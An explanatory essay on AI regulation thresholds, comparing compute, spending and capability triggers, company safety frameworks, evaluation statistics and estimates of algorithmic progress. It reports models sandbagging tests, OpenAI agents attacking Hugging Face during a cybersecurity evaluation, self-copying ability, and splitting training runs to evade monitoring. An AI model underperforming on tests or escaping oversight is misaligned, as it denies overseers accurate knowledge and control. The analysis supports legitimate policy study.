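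A spending threshold has a related weakness with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company below the threshold could publish a powerful model without having any duties. A larger company would have duties when it published one, but someone who later removed the model's safeguards on a small budget would not. A compute threshold would at least cover the original model, whatever its developer's size, if training had used enough compute.

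Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The law would apply to any company that had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, perhaps with a research spending test as well, and its duties would cover the whole company. California's SB 53 is similar, but its second test, for the stricter duties, uses revenue instead of research spending. The two tests can select different companies, since a revenue test would miss a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything. The investment firm a16z, which backs AI startups, prefers revenue because it thinks thresholds based on development costs fail to separate small companies from large ones (a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*).

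### Training spread over many sites

Dean Ball had earlier made a separate argument against compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional soon after the SB 1047 veto. American proposals at the time would have made data centres verify the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model. Ball pointed out that a customer could train one model in three or four data centres at once and stay below the limit at each.

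Dividing a training run makes it harder for outsiders to detect but does not reduce its total compute, so the developer would still have whatever duties the law attaches to that total. Ball did not expect OpenAI or its main rivals to hide their work this way, but he worried that somebody else might. He also acknowledged that nobody knew whether training could be split between data centres owned by different companies.

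Transformer calls a secret run at the frontier "vanishingly unlikely" because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, lie to the government about it, and accept a good chance of getting caught. The strength of this argument depends on who does the training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet with nobody in overall control.

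Large companies have good reason to link their sites, because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place for an enormous data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a training run using 10 gigawatts could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a project would be hard to conceal. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute, even across several locations. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information to detect a customer who divided a run among them. The sites would also need large fibre-optic connections, for which Microsoft alone has reportedly signed contracts worth more than $10 billion.

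Training over the internet would be harder to monitor, but slow connections limit it. Each computer adjusts its own copy of the model, so the computers must keep exchanging their changes. With the simplest method and a typical home connection, training a model of 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A method called DiLoCo lets each computer or site take as many as 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts the traffic about 500-fold but makes the model learn less efficiently. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to match its performance.

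In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. The compute used to train them was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up within the decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak, which is above the European threshold but a fifth of the American one.

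The danger to a compute threshold is therefore greater when the threshold is lower. The largest active network Epoch AI found was performing about 9 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed it would need three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations and just over four months to reach 10^25, but only 13 days to reach 10^24, the limit in the draft treaties that would ban larger runs. The argument from cost is also much weaker at that limit, because a run of 10^24 operations would cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

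People who want the option of a ban therefore take the problem more seriously. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) lists distributed training among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced one of the draft treaties. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He acknowledges that lower limits would make monitoring more intrusive and that skilled adversaries might disguise their traffic.

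Reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful answers, could make training easier to spread out, because many computers can generate answers separately and exchange updates less often. The company Prime Intellect has used more than 800 participating machines to post-train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, some of the large facilities and cables that Heim and Pilz expect governments to watch may become less necessary.

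### Where the critics disagree

Critics of compute thresholds want different things. Hooker would still single out models for scrutiny, with compute as one part of an index. Bommasani and colleagues would also keep compute, as a filter alongside other measures, and they advise against generic developer thresholds.

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that regulation based on models has serious downsides even with the best possible threshold, and that policymakers should assume by default that they do not control AI. He accepted compute thresholds only for a temporary purpose, such as getting the four largest developers to discuss their plans with the government. In a later, more moderate paper, he and Ramakrishnan allow some rules about models within a system that regulates companies, and leave open whether the companies' duties should be light or as strict as those for nuclear power. a16z goes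 further than either piece, objecting to regulating AI development itself and preferring rules on how people use AI.

Transformer warns that without compute thresholds, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would ruin many startups. This is a strong objection to relying on capability tests alone, but it does not apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose spending threshold would also spare small companies the expensive tests. Spending and compute thresholds differ most for a capable model from a developer that spends little. A spending threshold would miss it, and a compute threshold would too if the developer had trained it efficiently. Hooker's index might catch it, but only after someone had tested it.

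## The case for thresholds set on tested capabilities

A capable model from a small, efficient developer could fall below both a compute threshold and a spending threshold. Another approach is to base the threshold on what the model can do. If tests showed that it could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, its developer would have to add certain safeguards, however little the training had cost. A very large model with no dangerous abilities would not need those safeguards. Better algorithms would not make such a threshold obsolete, because it refers to the ability, not the compute needed to produce it.

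Policy researchers call such a promise an "if-then commitment". Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, links interest in these commitments to disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Someone who doubts that dangerous abilities are coming soon can still accept a rule that applies only if they arrive. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But Open Philanthropy also warned that capability tests were not on track to fill the role people expected of them.

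*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats capability thresholds as a compromise. Ideally, a company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might require that a model raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. Because nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, the paper recommends using the acceptable level of risk to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, then basing most decisions on tests for those capabilities. In the long run, it favors having regulators set the acceptable level, because they have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

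### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies have written many of these thresholds themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy METR studied in August 2024 set them for abilities such as helping with biological weapons or automating AI research. The developers promise that when a model approaches a threshold, they will protect its weights better against theft and limit dangerous uses.

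The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still listed as current in December, includes a threshold for systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A tester can start with written questions about biology, because a model that gets them wrong is unlikely to be much help to an amateur. But Anthropic (2026) reports that by February 2026 its models were passing most of the tests it could run quickly. A high score does not show that an amateur could do the practical work, so the company supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

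OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human involvement, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. A model also reaches the level if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended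 targets.

OpenAI judges this from its own evaluations and from expert assessments. A tester could give a model copies of well-defended programs and count the working exploits, but someone would still have to decide which programs qualify as "hardened" and how many qualify as "many".

Companies disagree even about which abilities need a threshold. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wanted the company to keep the persuasion threshold. That September, Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels, added one to its *Frontier Safety Framework* for models that could systematically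 and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a result.

Company thresholds also have a role in law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how California's SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management and gives government bodies power to check their claims. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document that applies parts of its framework to Californian and European requirements. But company policies may give regulators little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and concluded that they were better suited to internal use than to outside accountability, partly because they left so much to company discretion or later decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

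### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Tests can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a policy also needs a rule for that case. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had two main sets of safeguards in use or in preparation, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and the stricter ASL-3. A model could stay under ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If Anthropic could not tell whether a model met that condition, the model would get the stricter safeguards.

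Claude Opus 4 was the first such model. Its system card, Anthropic's published account of the tests, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) cites this decision as an example of the rule in practice. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

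Anthropic later reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost to its business, so little was lost if the model was in fact below the threshold. The decision was less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to convince governments and rival companies to act, but being unable to rule out that a model has crossed one is weak evidence for that purpose.

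A similar decision by OpenAI in August 2026 was more disruptive. Early evaluations of Astra, an unreleased model, led the company to announce that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described the Critical level as sounding extremely high.

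OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider effects on the company's work. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began monitoring all use of Astra that involves tools, and estimated that such monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute involved. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Astra results and the attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, so the threshold alone may not have been enough to cause it.

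### What a failed test rules out

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 50 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. The test therefore rules out only success rates above roughly 6%, at 95% confidence. When every trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit.

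| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 5.8% may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Twelve attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success, and 40 attempts would give about a 91% chance. The same rate matters much less when a single failure uses up rare materials or alerts the police.

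Real trials are rarely independent. Fifty attempts might be five at each of ten tasks. If the model either always solves a given task or never does, the testers have only ten independent results, and the limit rises to 26%. The tasks most relevant to serious harm are often long and expensive to set up, so testers tend to have few of them.

The calculation also depends on the testers having got the model's best performance, which is the purpose of elicitation. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and a person or program picks the best. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a single attempt will succeed at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time. If the user can recognise a correct answer, this is as good as a model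 that succeeds 64% of the time on a single attempt. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

Anthropic's first policy called for testers to use 1% of the training compute for elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it would expect from an attacker. The new rule reflects the threat more closely but is harder for outsiders to check. It is also hard to satisfy, because someone who stole a model's weights could keep improving their prompts and retraining the model for years.

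Running more trials does not help if a model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and is developing ways to test for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

To show that a model is below a threshold, a company therefore has to combine many imperfect pieces of evidence into an argument. Anthropic has required such an argument since October 2024, instead of tests fixed in advance. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that a crossing was getting harder to rule out, and that the decision relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like.

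METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research that spring and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and earlier METR research finding that people answer such questions unreliably.

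### Testing during training

If developers wait to test a model until it is finished, it could be used internally or stolen before then. Testing can also cause harm itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations, so a threshold that took effect only at release would have come too late.

Supporters of capability thresholds answer that developers can test checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. If a checkpoint gets too close to a threshold, the developer can pause training to add safeguards. The tests need a safety margin because the model keeps improving between them.

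Anthropic's first policy required tests to show that a model would stay below the threshold even if its effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, increased sixfold. From October 2024, the company carried out a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of post-training improvements. It had lengthened the interval from three months, which it found left too little time for good tests.

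How long a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, the margin would last less than five.

In practice Anthropic could not establish the margin. It reported in 2024 that its tests in one area were not designed to establish it, and that with its methods it could not confidently predict how a model would perform after a further sixfold increase. It relied on rough predictions instead and dropped the sixfold figure from the policy. Google DeepMind's framework uses "early warning" tests, with an alert level that a model should reach before it gains the dangerous capability. This has the same difficulty, since someone has to judge how far below the threshold to set the alert.

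Developers could also report earlier. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that before a large run, companies could disclose the capability they expect, whether it will come near a threshold, and how they will monitor the model as it trains. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* applies a similar idea to developers whose models are less advanced. They would regularly check that their models score below conservative limits on general benchmarks, and use scaling laws to estimate how much compute would push a model past those limits. Stricter measures would begin once a model crossed a limit. Both ideas depend on forecasts, so compute keeps some of its advantage before training.

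### Rewording the thresholds as models came near

When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, language models did little except chat. Its thresholds described abilities that no model had, and the company found problems with the wording only as models approached those abilities. Some thresholds were too low. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level first described, would need only further tests, not ASL-3 safeguards.

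The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed most often:

| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI fully automates entry-level research work, or dramatically speeds up effective scaling |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall capabilities; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
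| July 2026 | The rate doubles, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

Anthropic made the April change because readers had noticed that the February wording could refer either to progress or to productivity, and the difference is large. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, or three years of algorithmic progress in one year.

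Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need compute for their experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. In that model, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with the same experimental compute takes nine times as much labour. In Anthropic's example, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. A company could therefore have passed the threshold on one reading of the February text while still being far below it on the other.

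The July revision addressed a case that nobody had considered, in which AI could be greatly speeding up research while other sources of progress, such as growth in compute, slowed down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. In the changelog, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

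The biology thresholds needed similar work. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Since May 2026 the corresponding threshold has depended on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would have to recruit if it had only the AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date for comparison, each new model would look harmless next to the one before it.

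The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

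Most of Anthropic's rewording fixed real ambiguities, and four months after the July revision the company declared that it had met the revised threshold. Both facts count against the suspicion that Anthropic relaxed its rules just as they were about to constrain it, although the softer consequences fit that suspicion and the July revision did exclude a case that might otherwise have counted. OpenAI also plans to revise its framework after its experience with Astra.

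### Measured acceleration as a trigger

The threshold that Anthropic declared met shows how a trigger based on a measured rate of progress works in practice. In its August 2026 report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

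No measurement of AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the index gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

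Applying the threshold also means judging how much of the acceleration AI caused, because more staff or chips can speed up progress too. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

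Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the private evidence, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and the overall rate of progress. Zinner explains that the policy counts expectations because an acceleration shows up in benchmark trends only after the research behind it has happened. Using forecasts allows the threshold to be triggered earlier, but it also makes the decision harder to verify, and Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for others to judge them.

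### Proposals to tie duties to an index

Some proposals would write general measures of this kind into law. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring AI companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, for example 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to safety work that they publish. The government would measure the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with something like the ECI, and adjust these minimums according to the results. It would keep some benchmarks private so that companies could not train for them.

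An index suits a rule meant to control the general pace of progress better than it suits a rule about weapons, because no score has to correspond to a particular danger. But a regulator would have to choose between methods with which METR got answers from 1.1 to 2.9, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would argue for the method that favoured them. Private benchmarks make cheating harder, but also make it harder for a company to challenge a score it thinks is wrong.

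Lifland and colleagues also propose limiting the capability of the models that companies may use for AI research. They suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, rather than setting a maximum score. An inspector can check a date much more easily than a capability. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, nine months corresponds to about ten points. If that pace doubled, the same delay would hold researchers back by about 20 points, so the rule would become stricter as faster progress made it more important.

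Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has adopted a weaker version of this idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits on AI improving itself, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. At a rate of 14 points a year, ECI rises about half a point in 14 days and about three and a half points in 90. All of these waiting periods require someone to decide what counts as a new model and to tell when employees are using AI for AI research, which is difficult in a company where they use it for almost everything.

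Lifland and colleagues think the best option in principle is a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging each company. This would reward a company for choosing safer methods even if they were less efficient, which neither an index nor a waiting period does. But nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably, which is why Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung settled for capability thresholds. Lifland and colleagues add that the more subjective the assessment, the more damage an incompetent or malicious government could do with it.

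## How closely training compute tracks capability

Training compute is easier to assess than capability or risk, but it is of little use as a stand-in if it tracks what models can do poorly. Researchers have tested the link between compute and capability with scaling experiments and data on hundreds of released models, and have tried to measure how quickly that link changes.

### What the scaling law predicts

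The best-known evidence for a link comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, or average prediction error, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data. The team estimated the constants from its experiments as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team trained to test it.

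Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the law also connects compute to loss. The first two rows below describe real models. The other two show the loss the formula predicts when Chinchilla's parameters and data are increased by equal factors.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Error from size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
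| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 10 times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.86 |
| 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, was four times the size of Chinchilla but was trained on much less text. With nearly the same compute, Chinchilla had a lower loss and answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. So even the loss, which the scaling law predicts, depends on how a developer divides the compute between model size and training data.

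The law predicts a model's average error in guessing the next token. A loss of 1.94 means that Chinchilla typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. With a hundred times the compute, that would rise to about 16%, and the most any model could reach is about 18%. Nobody could tell from these percentages whether the larger model can do a particular task, such as planning a chemical synthesis.

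A model's loss can also improve without its abilities improving. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite cases where scores on a task levelled off while loss kept falling, and tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Too much fine-tuning can even harm a model's task performance while its loss improves smoothly.

### Compute and test scores in released models

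Lennart Heim also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025) with Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre. The study describes pre-training compute as strongly correlated with loss, weakly correlated with scores averaged over many tasks, and an unreliable predictor of performance on a single task.

GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, illustrates the middle step. In data from Epoch AI, most models trained with less than 10^24 operations did little better than guessing, which would give 25%. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Individual models were often far from the trend:

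| Model | Date of version | Estimated compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 34% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

Eleven months after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 outscored it with about a twentieth of the compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, attributes such gaps to better methods. Denain also notes that the trend between compute and accuracy leaves out many of the best models, such as o1, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for them.

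*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and separates the effects of compute, release date and developer. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

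Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. Much of the rest came from differences between individual models that neither the date nor the developer explained. Among models from the same company, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They got this figure by breaking down the scores of the best models at the beginning and end of the period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the first model's score and 88% of the second's. This supports the claim that scale drove most of the improvement in the best models over two years, but it doesn't show that compute would correctly rank the leading models of any one month. The dataset also excludes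 reasoning models.

The 88% may also be too high. Mertens and colleagues put the growth in the top model's compute at nearly 5,000-fold over the period. By other estimates, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Combined with Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, that implies growth of only about 260-fold. If the lower figure is right, other factors must explain more of GPT-4.5's score.

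Training compute tracks capability much more closely when the training method stays the same. Meta released eight Llama 3 language models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used them to estimate how scores rise with pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a simple formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. Much of the scatter among released models therefore seems to come from differences in data and methods, which a regulator who knows only the compute total cannot see.

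Compute may be a better guide to the highest score a developer can reach than to the score of a particular model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates an upper limit on the scores that models reach after post-training for each level of pre-training compute. The calibration error was 2.2% on models not used for fitting. Such a limit suits a precautionary filter, since a regulator mainly wants to know what a model might be able to do. But it would need regular updating, because better methods raise it. Better methods also inflate the correlation between compute and capability across several years, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

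### How fast the link drifts

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. About five weeks later, it will take less than 10^25, so a model with the abilities that the American threshold was meant to cover could fall below the European threshold as well.

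*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses the same rate in chips. A model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024. A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, so the cost of matching a $70 million training run would fall to less than $5 million in two years.

The threefold figure comes mainly from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. They collected the reported losses of 231 language models and added time to a scaling law, so that each parameter and each token of text could count for more in later years. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

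Ho has since criticised this method in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower. Large models also tend to come from developers with good methods, so it is hard to tell from past data how much of an improvement came from scale.

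In their 2025 work on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from other sources of improvement. They compared models within each of Meta's Llama families, whose members share a training method, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. They then measured how much leading models had improved beyond what their extra compute would explain. Their central estimate was sixfold a year, but it depends heavily on which Llama family is used. The estimate is fivefold with the original Llama family, fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and each family contributed only four models.

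Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements since the LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, together cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate savings would give 21.7.

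Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about sixfold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they put the total gain since 2012 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann's team had found.

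If this is right, better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware. Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms would then have come from using a few inventions at ever larger scales. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so the results for the largest models are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not cover improvements in data or post-training.

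Estimates are much higher when they use only the most efficient models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a series of capability levels and, for each one, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had needed. A line through these models shows how fast the minimum compute for that level falls, and a weighted average across levels gives a decline of about 60-fold a year.

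In Mertens and colleagues' dataset, the measured efficiency gain depends heavily on whether one tracks the typical model or the smallest model to reach a given score. The typical model became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5 times as efficient each year. The training compute of the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. Spread over two years, those are annual reductions of about 7-fold and 90-fold. Developers can set such records by training small, specialised models for the kind of question in the test, so the highest rates probably exaggerate the spread of general capability.

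Another method, used in *The Price of Progress* (2025), starts from the price of using a model with a given benchmark score, which had fallen five- to tenfold a year. The paper then looks only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides by the fall in hardware costs, which leaves a fall of about threefold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6 times a year by holding the data and model size fixed, which excludes some of the main ways developers have improved efficiency.

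Epoch AI's best guess in 2026, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and fiftyfold. It suspects that much of the gain came from better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples generated by other models. The last column below applies each estimate to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed in two years |
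|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Data and model size held fixed | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 2.3 × 10^25 |
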